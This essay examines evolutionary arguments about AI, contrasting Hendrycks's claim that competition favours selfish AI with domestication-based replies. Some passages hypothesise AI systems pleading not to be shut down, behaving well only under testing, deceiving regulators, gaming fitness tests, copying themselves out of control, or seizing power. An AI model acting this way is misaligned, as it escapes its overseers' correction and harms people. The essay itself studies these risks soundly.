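# Would selection pressures favour AI systems that integrate with human society?

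## Selection among AI systems and what integration means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots, coding assistants and fraud detectors differ in how widely they spread. Developers copy and adapt some models and abandon others, customers pay for one product and ignore its rival, and regulators can keep a system off the market. A selection pressure is anything that makes some variants of a system spread more than others. A selector is whoever or whatever determines which variants spread. Most selectors today are people, but an AI system can also be one, for instance when an automated agent picks which model to pass a task to. An open environment such as the internet can also be a selector, if programs copy themselves there and nobody chooses among them.

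Researchers who apply tools from evolutionary biology to AI disagree about where these pressures lead. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition favours systems that displace people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) build a model in which selection can favour systems that help people under some conditions. Much may depend on who does the selecting. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

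### The conditions for natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave perhaps the most cited short statement of natural selection. He reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents pass on their reproductive success to their offspring. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) points out that the last principle is slightly too strong. Suppose that tall individuals leave more offspring and that height is inherited. The next generation will be taller even if height stops affecting reproductive success after that. Parents therefore have to pass on the trait, not their reproductive success. Lewontin's later wording fixes this and gives the usual trio of variation, heredity and differential reproduction.

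In AI, variation comes from training, which sets a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and from fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a narrower job. Heredity comes from copying. The blogger bturtel observes in *Darwin's LLMs* that a copied file of weights behaves identically and that a fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's traits unless the new training overwrites them. Developers can also distil a model by training a new one on its outputs, which passes on behaviour without copying the weights. Differential reproduction comes from deployment and investment, since a company runs more copies of a model that sells and investors pay for its successor. Downloads of language models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, range from none to millions, according to bturtel.

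The theory of natural selection applies even when engineers design the variants and managers choose among them. Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random, and he sees no important theoretical divide between natural and artificial selection, since preference and choice play a part in many cases that biologists call natural. Inheritance does not have to be exact either. Offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the population, and a distilled model can meet that condition. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed for a cultural one. The theory also does not require self-sufficiency, which answers bturtel's objection that AI models need people and hardware to replicate. A biological virus evolves even though it needs a host cell.

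It is harder to say whether retiring models counts as evolution by natural selection. If a company switches off half its models and builds no new ones, the mix of models changes, but none has reproduced. Godfrey-Smith is inclined to treat such culling as part of evolution by natural selection but not sufficient for it. The simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* support a looser definition, under which a population can evolve even if its members never reproduce. The difference matters little for AI, because developers both retire models and build successors.

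The conditions for evolution are easy to meet. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) concludes that modern AI systems already meet them, but adds that languages and technologies also evolve, and nobody concludes from this that languages will soon escape human control. The current disagreement is about control. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is.

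### What counts as one AI system

Lewontin's principles apply to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, from molecules to whole populations. At least five things in AI could fit this description.

| Unit | What increases when it spreads | Main selectors |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance: one copy at work | Copies at work at the same time | Users, operators, AI systems that assign tasks |
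| Model: one fixed set of weights | Deployments and downloads | Developers, buyers |
| Lineage: models with an inherited design, such as a family and its successors | Successors, including distilled ones | Developers, investors |
| Product: a model with its interface, instructions and price | Customers | Buyers, regulators |
| Firm | Revenue and computing power | Investors, customers, regulators |

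AI instances can far outnumber lineages. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Those agents may all belong to one lineage, and a fault in their shared weights or infrastructure could stop them all.

One event can also be a success for one unit and a failure for another. A company that distils an expensive model into a cheaper one and then retires the original has ended a model but extended its lineage. If a company keeps its chatbot's name and customers but replaces the underlying model with a competitor's, the product survives and the old lineage loses its place in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact with the environment as wholes and so affect which replicators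 multiply. Weights are replicators. The product is an interactor because it is what customers use, and a good interface can spread mediocre weights. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want risk assessments to examine both the model and the agentic system around it, meaning the software that lets it act.

Selection can favour a trait at one level and oppose it at another. Lewontin's example is a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*. Inside a cell, the abnormal particles that carry the mutation suppress the normal ones and take over, but a mould with only abnormal particles dies, so the mixture persists.

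Something similar could happen with AI agents inside firms. Suppose two firms each run 100 agents, some of which defer to staff while the rest act without asking. Firm X starts with 80 deferential agents and firm Y with 20. Managers in both firms find the independent agents quicker and copy them faster, but customers prefer firm X. After a year, X has 156 deferential agents and 44 independent ones, while Y has 18 and 82. The deferential share has fallen inside each firm, from 80% to 78% in X and from 20% to 18% in Y. Across both firms together, it has risen from 50% to 58% because X, which has more deferential agents, has doubled in size. Studying only the agents within a firm would therefore suggest that selection works against deference, while studying the whole market would suggest the opposite. The rise may not last. If each group of agents keeps growing at its first-year rate, the independent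 agents in firm X will eventually outnumber all the others.

### Losing share and dying out

Counting offspring can mislead because it ignores how long reproduction takes, so it is safer to compare growth rates over a fixed period. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that both reproduce by splitting in two, type A every day and type B every second day. Every individual leaves two offspring, but A multiplies by 2 per day and B by √2 (about 1.41), so A comes to dominate. An AI lineage whose developers release successors twice as often has the same sort of advantage.

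Take two model families with 10,000 running copies each. One grows by 10% per cycle and the other by 5%. After 20 cycles the faster family has 10,000 × 1.10²⁰, or about 67,300 copies, and the slower has 10,000 × 1.05²⁰, or about 26,500. The faster family's share of the total is

1.10²⁰ / (1.10²⁰ + 1.05²⁰) ≈ 6.73 / (6.73 + 2.65) ≈ 0.72.

The faster family has gone from half the total to about 72%, so selection has favoured it. But the slower family has also grown, to more than two and a half times its starting size. After 100 cycles, it would make up less than 1% of the total but have over 130 times as many copies as it began with. Lewontin made the same point with bacteria. Two strains with more broth than they can use are still under selection if they divide at different speeds.

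For a family's number of copies to fall, there must also be some other condition, such as a limit on total copies or a negative growth rate. If computing power allowed only 20,000 copies in all and the shares changed as before, the slower family would fall to about 5,700 copies after 20 cycles. With negative growth, a family can gain share while it shrinks. If one family shrinks by 5% per cycle and its rival by 10%, the first rises from half the total to about 75% in 20 cycles while losing almost two thirds of its copies.

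AI systems that work with people could keep multiplying even if systems that bypass people grow faster, as long as computing power, money and customers keep growing too. A rising share for the cooperative systems would not be much comfort if the other kind were still growing and did enough damage.

### Four meanings of integration

Integration is an AI system's lasting involvement with people and their institutions. The word covers four relations that can come apart.

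Dependence means that a system needs people in order to run, recover from faults or make copies of itself. A voice-cloning program that fraudsters use to impersonate a victim's relatives by phone is dependent in this sense. Its operators pay for the servers and install it on new machines, and it would stop without them.

Mutual benefit means that both sides gain, and biologists call it mutualism when the sides are two populations. For example, a translation app gives travellers translations they want, and their subscriptions pay for more copies of the app and for its next version. The AI side gains only in having more copies and successors, and the system doesn't need wishes or feelings to gain in this way.

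An institutional role is a place in an organisation's procedures. Many banks, for example, screen payments with a fraud-detection model before releasing them. Staff follow up its warnings, auditors inspect its records, and the bank would have to rewrite the procedure to remove it. A system can keep such a role after it stops being useful, as some old booking systems have.

Merger is the fullest form of integration, in which person and machine become parts of one unit. The everyday case is a smartphone assistant that keeps its owner's appointments and finds every route, so that the owner manages badly without it. Open Forum's article mentions smartphones as a model for a human-machine symbiosis that could one day produce a new kind of individual. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* explains that in biology a transition in individuality involves a new higher-level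 unit of selection. People and phones have not formed one yet, since they still reproduce separately.

Dependence without mutual benefit is common. The fraudsters' program depends on people and spreads because it serves the few who select it, though it harms everyone it calls. Computer viruses are an older example, which Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, discuss as forerunners of artificial organisms. Human programmers made most of the changes to the viruses of the 1980s, as Farmer and Belin note, yet in 1988 one of these viruses stopped computers at many major universities and national laboratories. Lo and Zhao make the general point that a lineage may need human resources to reproduce and still gain no advantage over its rivals by benefiting people.

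### Arising, lasting and being enough

Lo and Zhao also insist on separating three questions about AI behaviour that benefits people: whether selection produces it, whether it persists, and whether there is enough of it for people to survive. The same questions apply to every meaning of integration, and answering yes to one does not answer the other two.

Integration might arise but not last. Buyers might at first prefer an assistant that leaves decisions to staff, because they do not trust it with more, and switch to full automation once they do. Integration might also last but meet too few of people's needs. For example, selection could settle on systems that devote a tenth of their activity to things people need, when people need three tenths. That arrangement could be stable and still leave people worse off. Survival is not enough either, since people could survive alongside AI systems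 and be poor, or have no say in anything that matters.

### From Butler to artificial life

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, the English writer Samuel Butler proposed that usefulness to man does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed the letter on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. Butler expected machines to surpass people in time and to keep them roughly as people keep horses and dogs. He thought the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people, just as people need the lower animals. People would feed the machines, repair them and assist at the birth of their young.

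The comparison with animals is weaker than Butler needed, because people depend on sheep and look after them but also eat them. Butler saw the difficulty and replied that machines could not eat us, and that meat-eating had in any case added more to the happiness of animals than it had taken away. He also saw that machines would depend on people only until they developed reproductive organs of their own, and he thought they might, since people had an interest in bringing this about. The letter, which reads partly as satire, closes by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine.

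Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms within fifty to a hundred years and described two stages in their development. At first, people would modify the "genomes" of their machines for commercial purposes, much as carmakers revise the blueprints of cars. They called this a symbiosis that benefits both people and machines. Later, the machines could gain control of their own genomes and become "self-modifying, autonomous tools". Evolution would then be very fast, because designed improvements would pass directly to the next generation.

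This is a modern form of Butler's worry about reproductive organs. Farmer and Belin argued that economic and political pressures would drive artificial life towards abilities equal or superior to those of humans, and that this might bring it into competition with people. They wanted people to shape the new organisms early, while they still could, and warned that self-reproducing weapons might prove impossible to dismantle. They hoped that, in the longer run, great intelligence might lead to enlightened behaviour, but they gave no evolutionary reason why it should.

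## The argument that competition favours AI systems that displace people

Farmer and Belin expected economic pressure to bring machines into competition with people. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, turned a similar expectation into an argument with explicit premises. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. His argument runs as follows:

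1. Competition among firms and among militaries rewards those that automate work and delegate decisions to AI.
2. Selection, more than anyone's intentions, therefore shapes the most influential AI systems.
3. Selection tends to produce selfish traits.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to act against human interests.

He is somewhat cautious in making the argument. He writes that selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development, and his conclusion describes what he expects if nobody intervenes.

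### Competition and delegation

The argument starts with ordinary business decisions. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), a short version for Time magazine, Hendrycks imagines a chief executive who asks an AI assistant to draft emails. It does this well, so the executive lets it run the inbox, then buy things, then design products. After months without an error, the executive stops checking its work. Firms that restrict their AI systems more tightly fall behind. Because each step saves money, the executive's role eventually becomes nominal, even though nobody in the story wants to lose control.

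Military competition could work the same way, with higher stakes. Hendrycks imagines a war in which commanders believe that giving their AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that holding back while the enemy does not would mean certain defeat. Commanders who think that defeat would destroy their country may accept that risk. The enemy's commanders face the same choice, so both sides may take the risk.

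Selection then works on the details of each system. Suppose that one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options and does better whenever undetected lawbreaking is profitable, so other firms copy it. Selection can also favour integration that makes a system hard to remove, even if the integration does not benefit people. Managers can switch off an agent that does one small job, but they will hesitate to switch off one that runs half the office's procedures.

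Hendrycks also points out that developers have repeatedly given up transparency for performance. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself, and its developers could not read its reasoning in the same way. Large language models have abilities that their developers discovered only after release. This history is stronger evidence that developers trade transparency for performance than that selection produces selfishness, because an opaque system can still do what its users want.

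### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, such as its weights or design, at the expense of others, even if the system has no intentions. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without malice, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats both. By the same standard, an AI system behaves selfishly if it pleads "please don't turn me off!" and its owner keeps it running, whether or not it feels anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likewise counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves many people jobless, even if it has no notion of what a human is.

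Hendrycks also counts AI systems as selfish if they are altruistic towards similar AI systems but not towards people. He compares them to a worker bee that dies defending its hive and so helps its relatives pass on the genes it shares with them.

The definition covers even quite harmless things. Spreadsheet programs were selfish in this sense because they spread partly at the expense of bookkeepers, but no spreadsheet resisted its users. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, makes a similar point about cocker spaniels. One could say that the spaniel's genes selfishly manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears that people find cute, yet the spaniel itself is gentle. In the ordinary sense, an agent is selfish if it pursues its own survival regardless of what anyone else wants. People who fear that AI systems will deceive their operators and refuse to shut down are worried about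 this ordinary kind of selfishness. Hendrycks needs to show that selection produces it, and examples of automation do not show that.

### Why altruism might not protect people

Natural selection also produces altruism. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for members of their group that have failed to feed. Hendrycks accepts such cases and asks whether the mechanisms behind them would lead AI systems to help people.

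Direct reciprocity means helping someone who is likely to return the favour. If a favour takes 2 units of effort and the return favour is worth 5, helping is worthwhile as long as the partner returns it more than 40% of the time. If the partner can only ever return 1 unit, helping is never worthwhile. Hendrycks expects people to have less and less to offer as AI improves. He compares people to ravens, which humans seldom cooperate with because ravens can do little in return. *Cooperation*, part of Hendrycks's textbook AI Safety Book, adds that people may also be slow to return favours, so AI systems may prefer each other as partners. In lecture slides that share the paper's title, Hendrycks also expects commerce to lose its value for AI systems as they advance. These are all predictions, and reciprocity can still work while people have something that AI systems or their developers need.

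In indirect reciprocity, an individual known to be helpful gets help from others, including some it has never helped. Hendrycks dismisses both direct and indirect reciprocity, arguing that people will have little to offer. But indirect reciprocity relies on help from third parties, which could be other AI systems. If AI systems took a rival's treatment of people as evidence of how it treats partners generally, treating people well could benefit the rival even when people could return nothing. To rule this out, Hendrycks would have to show that AI systems would ignore such evidence.

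Kin selection explains altruism between relatives. A gene for helping siblings can spread because siblings often carry the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when this happens, and *Evolution of Cooperation* gives his rule as r > c/b, which is equivalent to

r × b > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the altruist gives up, and b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has. Relatedness, r, is roughly 0 for a random member of the population and 1 for an identical copy.

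Suppose that an animal can give up 2 offspring so that another animal has 5 more. If the other animal is a full sibling, their relatedness, r, is 1/2. Multiplying r by the benefit gives 2.5, which exceeds 2, so selection favours the sacrifice. For a first cousin, r is 1/8 and the result is about 0.6, so selection opposes it. Now suppose that an AI agent can give up 2 copies of itself to provide the same benefit. If the recipient is another copy of the same model, r is 1 and the result is 5, so selection favours the sacrifice. If the recipient is a person, r is 0, and no benefit is large enough. Kin selection would therefore make AI systems favour each other, as Hendrycks argues. His paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, but his reasoning fits the correct version.

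Hamilton's rule only excludes help that leaves the helper with fewer offspring overall. An assistant that helps people and earns its developer money may be copied more as a result. Its net loss of offspring, c, is then negative, and the condition holds even when relatedness, r, is 0. Without kin selection, AI systems will not evolve to sacrifice themselves for people, but they could still evolve to help people in ways that increase their own number of copies.

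Group selection favours traits that help one group to beat another. Darwin's example was a tribe that defeats most other tribes because its members readily sacrifice themselves for the common good. Hendrycks argues that groups of people and AI systems will lose to groups made up only of AI systems, unless the people add something. Whether they do depends on the work and on the alternatives, so this claim rests on a forecast about AI capabilities. Hendrycks also warns that group selection breeds hostility to outsiders. Chimpanzees are often cooperative within their troop and vicious towards other troops, and AI systems could come to treat people as outsiders in the same way.

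Hendrycks leaves out network reciprocity, which *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* includes among the five main mechanisms of cooperation. When individuals deal only with a few neighbours, cooperators can form clusters and outperform defectors. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2019) describes a rule from theoretical models: the benefit of a cooperative act must exceed the cost of cooperating with all one's neighbours. If the benefit is 5 and the cost is 1 per neighbour, cooperation can spread among individuals with four neighbours but not among those with six. Experiments with people seem to confirm the rule, but not the models' assumption that people imitate their more successful neighbours. The mechanism might help people who work in small, stable groups with AI systems,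 but it would help them less if each system dealt with millions of users.

Some people hope that more intelligent AI systems will be more moral. Hendrycks thinks this would happen only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. He doubts that anyone should bet humanity's future on all three conditions. For instance, a powerful utilitarian system might conclude that replacing people with digital minds would produce more pleasure.

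### Altruism that outlives its usefulness

One reader of the paper raised an objection that applies to all of these mechanisms. Evolution shapes behaviour through psychological traits, and a trait that evolved because it was useful can also produce behaviour that isn't useful. For example, people care about animals that could never repay them, and some campaign against factory farming. AI systems might similarly learn to be kind to people while people still had something to offer, and stay kind afterwards. Or they might learn a kindness towards other AI systems that was broad enough to include people.

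Hendrycks has a possible answer, which he calls fitness convergence. If AI systems can edit their own values, those that value anything besides their own spread will lose to those that do not. How long kind systems last then depends on how much their kindness reduces their number of successors and how quickly AI generations pass. Suppose that kind systems make up 99% of a population and leave 1% fewer successors per generation than the rest. Their share falls to 1% after about 900 generations. That takes about 450 years if a new generation appears every six months, roughly the pace of commercial model releases, but only about 15 hours if one appears every minute. Hendrycks thinks that several AI generations could pass in minutes, which would leave little time for inherited kindness to protect anyone.

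### Whether markets select for selfishness

Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but argue that Hendrycks uses the term "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that competition is natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, then concludes that it will produce selfishness. They think this conclusion follows only if selection is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent does the choosing. Dog breeding also meets the minimal conditions, but it has produced meek, obedient dogs because breeders choose which dogs reproduce.

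Hendrycks anticipates the objection in an appendix. He says that people have to stay competitive, so they are not free to choose the AI systems they would ideally want. A manager who picks the most profitable agent is applying the market's selection pressure, so it matters little whether one calls the process natural or artificial selection.

This answer makes it plausible that competition determines which AI systems spread, but not that it favours selfish ones. Hendrycks says the conditions for evolution are so easy to meet that the only remaining question is how intense selection will be, but its direction matters just as much. Intense competition among airlines can make aircraft safer if passengers refuse to fly with careless airlines. Boudry and Friederich point to Pan Am, whose security failures came to light after one of its flights was bombed over Lockerbie in 1988. The legal settlements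 contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They add that nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. Hendrycks also cites aviation, using a 95% fall in deaths in American commercial aviation over twenty years as an argument for regulating AI.

The aviation comparison may overstate how well markets reward safety, however. Airlines benefit from being safe because the passengers who buy the tickets are also the people who die in crashes. A firm may instead gain when its AI agent deceives a regulator or ruins a competitor's staff. Competition will favour AI systems that serve their buyers, even by hurting other people, unless the harm brings the buyer legal penalties or a worse reputation.

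Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has more uses than a nuclear reactor and that engineers understand it less well, but do not think either difference would favour selfishness. They are probably too relaxed about engineers' poorer understanding, because buyers cannot select against a trait they cannot see. Hendrycks mentions the Volkswagen cars that ran cleanly during emissions tests but polluted on the road, and suggests that an AI agent could likewise behave well only while its developers were testing it.

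Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception cannot explain how selfishness arises. But deception could begin without a selfish aim. If developers reward a model whenever its answers seem right to them, they will sometimes reward falsehoods that match their mistakes, and the model will learn to tell people what they expect to hear. This tendency is much weaker than a drive for power, and for selection to produce such a drive gradually, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers acting against it.

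Boudry and Friederich agree with the other side that they would expect selfish and dangerous AI systems to result if such systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) restates that agreement.

### From losing at tasks to suffering harm

AI systems could beat people at every task without harming them. Hendrycks treats automation as a sign that natural selection favours AI over humans, but doing a task well is different from surviving or reproducing. A translator who loses her work to a program loses income, but she may find other work or receive a share of the wealth the program creates. To conclude that displacement leads to harm, Hendrycks also has to assume that people who stop being useful will lose the means to get what they need. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of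 human influence as institutions stop needing people, defend a premise like this.

Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* imagines two states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to satisfying its people's every desire. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. It becomes more powerful, may conquer the generous state and may eventually dispense with its own people.

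Much of this argument depends on conquest, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that either state would grow by 10% a year if it reinvested everything, and that spending on people reduces growth in proportion. The generous state spends 20% of its output on people and grows by 8% a year, while the frugal state spends 1% and grows by 9.9%. After 50 years, the frugal state's economy is about 2.4 times as large as the generous one's. But the generous state's economy has grown to about 47 times its original size, so its people could be far richer than before. They are harmed only if the frugal state attacks or takes resources they need. A defensive alliance, a treaty or the difficulty of conquest could prevent that. People in the frugal state are in more danger, because their own government gains by spending less on them.

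### Cowen's request for a model

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from verbal arguments alone. Cowen put Hendrycks's estimate of the probability of doom at above 80%. Evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and Cowen asked why Hendrycks had not built one.

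One objection to this argument is that people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least early on. For example, users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some buyers may want ruthless agents, but Cowen doubts that most do, since people do not generally look for ruthless employees.

People can also use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to results when the person hiring it cannot watch everything it does. If the agent is indifferent to risk, such a contract can in theory achieve the best possible outcome, because the agent can bear the full consequences of its choices. An agent that dislikes risk needs some protection from bad luck, which weakens its incentives, so it will do less than it should, but often still a fair amount. If AI systems did no useful work, people might stop investing in them, which would select against those systems.

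Hendrycks partly allows for Cowen's first effect. His paper lists usefulness among the traits that help AI systems spread, but it also lists merely appearing useful. The social media algorithms in his Time article spread because they hold users' attention, and he thinks they have done great harm. A model that includes Cowen's first effect would therefore need to distinguish pleasing people from benefiting them.

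A different difficulty is that the contracts work only if an AI system responds to the reward on offer and people can tell good results from bad ones. Results are easier to judge for a delivery schedule than for a long-term company strategy. Cowen's request is still fair, because Hendrycks identifies opposing forces and a verbal argument cannot establish which is stronger. Lo and Zhao's 2026 model is one attempt to work out the conditions.

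### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes three kinds of countermeasure and expects none of them to be enough alone. One is to give AI systems better motivations. For example, a system could simulate a "moral parliament", in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. If utilitarianism had 40% of the delegates, and Kantianism and virtue ethics had 30% each, the delegates would have to bargain, and no single theory's delegates could impose an extreme plan.

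Another proposal is to constrain AI systems from within. An artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, would keep working when nobody was watching. Developers could also use inspection tools to look for deceptive plans inside a model.

Hendrycks also wants institutions that encourage cooperation. Governments would regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and cooperative AI systems would band together against any that tried to seize power. He calls this coalition an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes. The coalition could turn on people, so he thinks it would have to remain in a symbiotic relationship with them.

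To keep it there, he suggests making AI systems' ability to spread depend on people, for instance by designing them to function properly only when people are well. He expects this integration by design to be unstable, since a system without the restriction could work more efficiently and spread faster, but it might give people more time.

All these remedies work by changing which AI systems spread, so Hendrycks's conclusion must depend on people failing to change it. He accepts this, and thinks unprecedented coordination between firms and nations could end the competition his argument relies on. He also concedes that altruistic AI systems might be the fittest, or that people might always control which systems are fittest, though he considers both unlikely by default. His textbook is more cautious than the paper's title. AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* describes extending Darwinism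 beyond biology as a "useful lens" on how the spread of AI could erode human control.

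## Domestication: people choosing which AI systems are copied

Domestication is evolution in which people choose which individuals reproduce, based on the traits they want. Farmers have done this with wheat and cattle for thousands of years, and the resulting plants and animals are mostly useful and easy to manage. Boudry and Friederich think that developers, buyers and regulators now choose which AI systems are copied in much the same way, so they doubt that competition will produce the selfish systems Hendrycks expects. Müller and colleagues answer that people kept control of their animals for reasons that may not apply to AI. The two sides have debated this since April 2026 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) and on Boudry's blog.

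### Darwinian spaces

Processes that meet Lewontin's three conditions can still differ a great deal. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith compares them by placing them in an imaginary space, where each dimension is a feature that a process can have to some degree. One dimension is how accurately offspring copy their parents. Another is whether small changes in design usually make small differences to success, so that a population can improve step by step. A third is how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck.

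Boudry and Friederich count empires as a marginal case, because empires grow and shrink but have no clear moment of reproduction. They also count most computer viruses as marginal, because these spread at different rates but never mutate. They argue that AI development is also some way from the typical case.

| Dimension | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Partly deliberate changes by engineers |
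| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including new designs |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from competitors' models and methods |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | People choose with some foresight |

The last row matters most to their argument. Even if engineers changed their models at random, they could still keep the variants that did what they wanted, and that choice would determine where the process led.

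The row on inheritance gives Boudry and Friederich's argument less support. They think natural selection weakens when improvements pass freely between lineages, since descent no longer forms a branching tree. But bacteria also take genes from unrelated bacteria, and antibiotic resistance spreads that way. According to Open Forum, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect this kind of exchange to make AI evolve faster, because a system could find and borrow code that helps it to replicate. A process can therefore be more dangerous even though it is less typically Darwinian.

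### Why breeders can favour docility

Dogs became meek because breeders often killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them. A market can select AI systems in the same way. If buyers drop every coding assistant that deletes files without asking, fiercer competition between developers will make such assistants disappear sooner. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems that serve people even slightly better to multiply over the generations.

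One test of domestication is who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems such as GPT-4 are more clearly domesticated. GPT-5 exists because GPT-4's developers decided to build a successor, not because GPT-4 competed with other models and copied itself with small changes.

An AI system can be dangerous even if people fully control its reproduction, because they may select it for harmful purposes. Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that "Man selects only for his own good". An army that bred AI systems for lethality would control their reproduction completely, just as breeders controlled the reproduction of fighting dogs.

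People also choose without meaning to. Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like without any plan to change the breed, and he placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Boudry and Friederich argue that habits and beliefs people copy without reflection also evolve fairly blindly, and can work against the people who carry them, as addictions and superstitions do. Many choices among AI systems may be like this, as when someone opens the same app every evening out of habit and helps it spread without intending to.

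Domestication is reassuring only while people control which AI systems are copied. Boudry and Friederich call AI systems feral if they reproduce without human supervision. They illustrate the danger with a scenario from Domingos, in which millions of robots in a walled park fight for control of a factory. The winners use it to build their offspring, and the robots become smarter and deadlier at every step.

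They add that if humans lost control, selection would not necessarily be blind, because an intelligent system could plan its own successors. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks's argument, but few people would find it reassuring, because such a system might choose successors by criteria that people reject.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make almost the same distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios. Their April 2026 paper is about evolvable AI, which they define as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. They expect current research to produce it soon.

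Their main example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. adaptivesoftware, in *The artificial life lesson*, explains that Ray wrote a single self-copying program and some rules about resources, and set no goal. The programs competed for memory and processor time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that parasites then appeared, which skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then hyperparasites evolved that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also arose, and cheats invaded them.

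Tierra shows that selfish behaviour can evolve in very simple software without anyone asking for it. But whether an open environment favours aggression may depend on the conditions. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes experiments in which the quality of simulated agents' sensors affected whether they evolved the ability to fight each other for resources. In small worlds, useful behaviours could emerge and then vanish because of early chance events.

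The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to current AI research. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests that version on benchmarks. As the agents get better at coding, this helps the system produce further improvements. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think techniques like this are moving gradually towards an ecosystem scenario.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people still decide which agents succeed. The agents are scored on two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which consists of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. An agent that was good at hiding from engineers would have no offspring unless it also scored well. Boudry seems right about this case. The agents write their own variations, but people wrote the tests and keep the process in a closed environment.

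People who choose which systems are copied can still get traits they did not want, because selection favours whatever scores well on their test. In 1994, Karl Sims had complete control over which of his virtual creatures reproduced, and he selected those with the highest average speed over a ten-second simulation. He hoped they would evolve ways of walking, but many instead became tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them forward fast enough to score well, as adaptivesoftware recounts.

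### Many selectors, before and after release

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that Boudry and Friederich assume a central breeder. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them cheaply, and thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors then influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than animal husbandry.

Boudry answers that husbandry was never centralised either. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs, often without any plan, producing many different varieties. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on selfishness.

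The domestication argument is a good answer to the claim that most AI systems will become selfish, but a weaker answer to concerns about the worst ones. Suppose that 1,000 groups modify open models and that each has a 0.5% chance per year of releasing a version that can copy itself out of control. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one group does so within a year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A bad dog breeder produces a few dangerous animals, which other people can catch, but a program that copies itself might spread much further before anyone stopped it.

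Selection continues after a developer finishes a model. A firm may select for docility, but platforms may then favour versions that hold users' attention or evade filters, and attackers will prefer versions that attack well. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this later selection can bring selfish traits back. They ask whether people were controlling the cannabis plant or the plant was controlling them when they bred it for a stronger effect.

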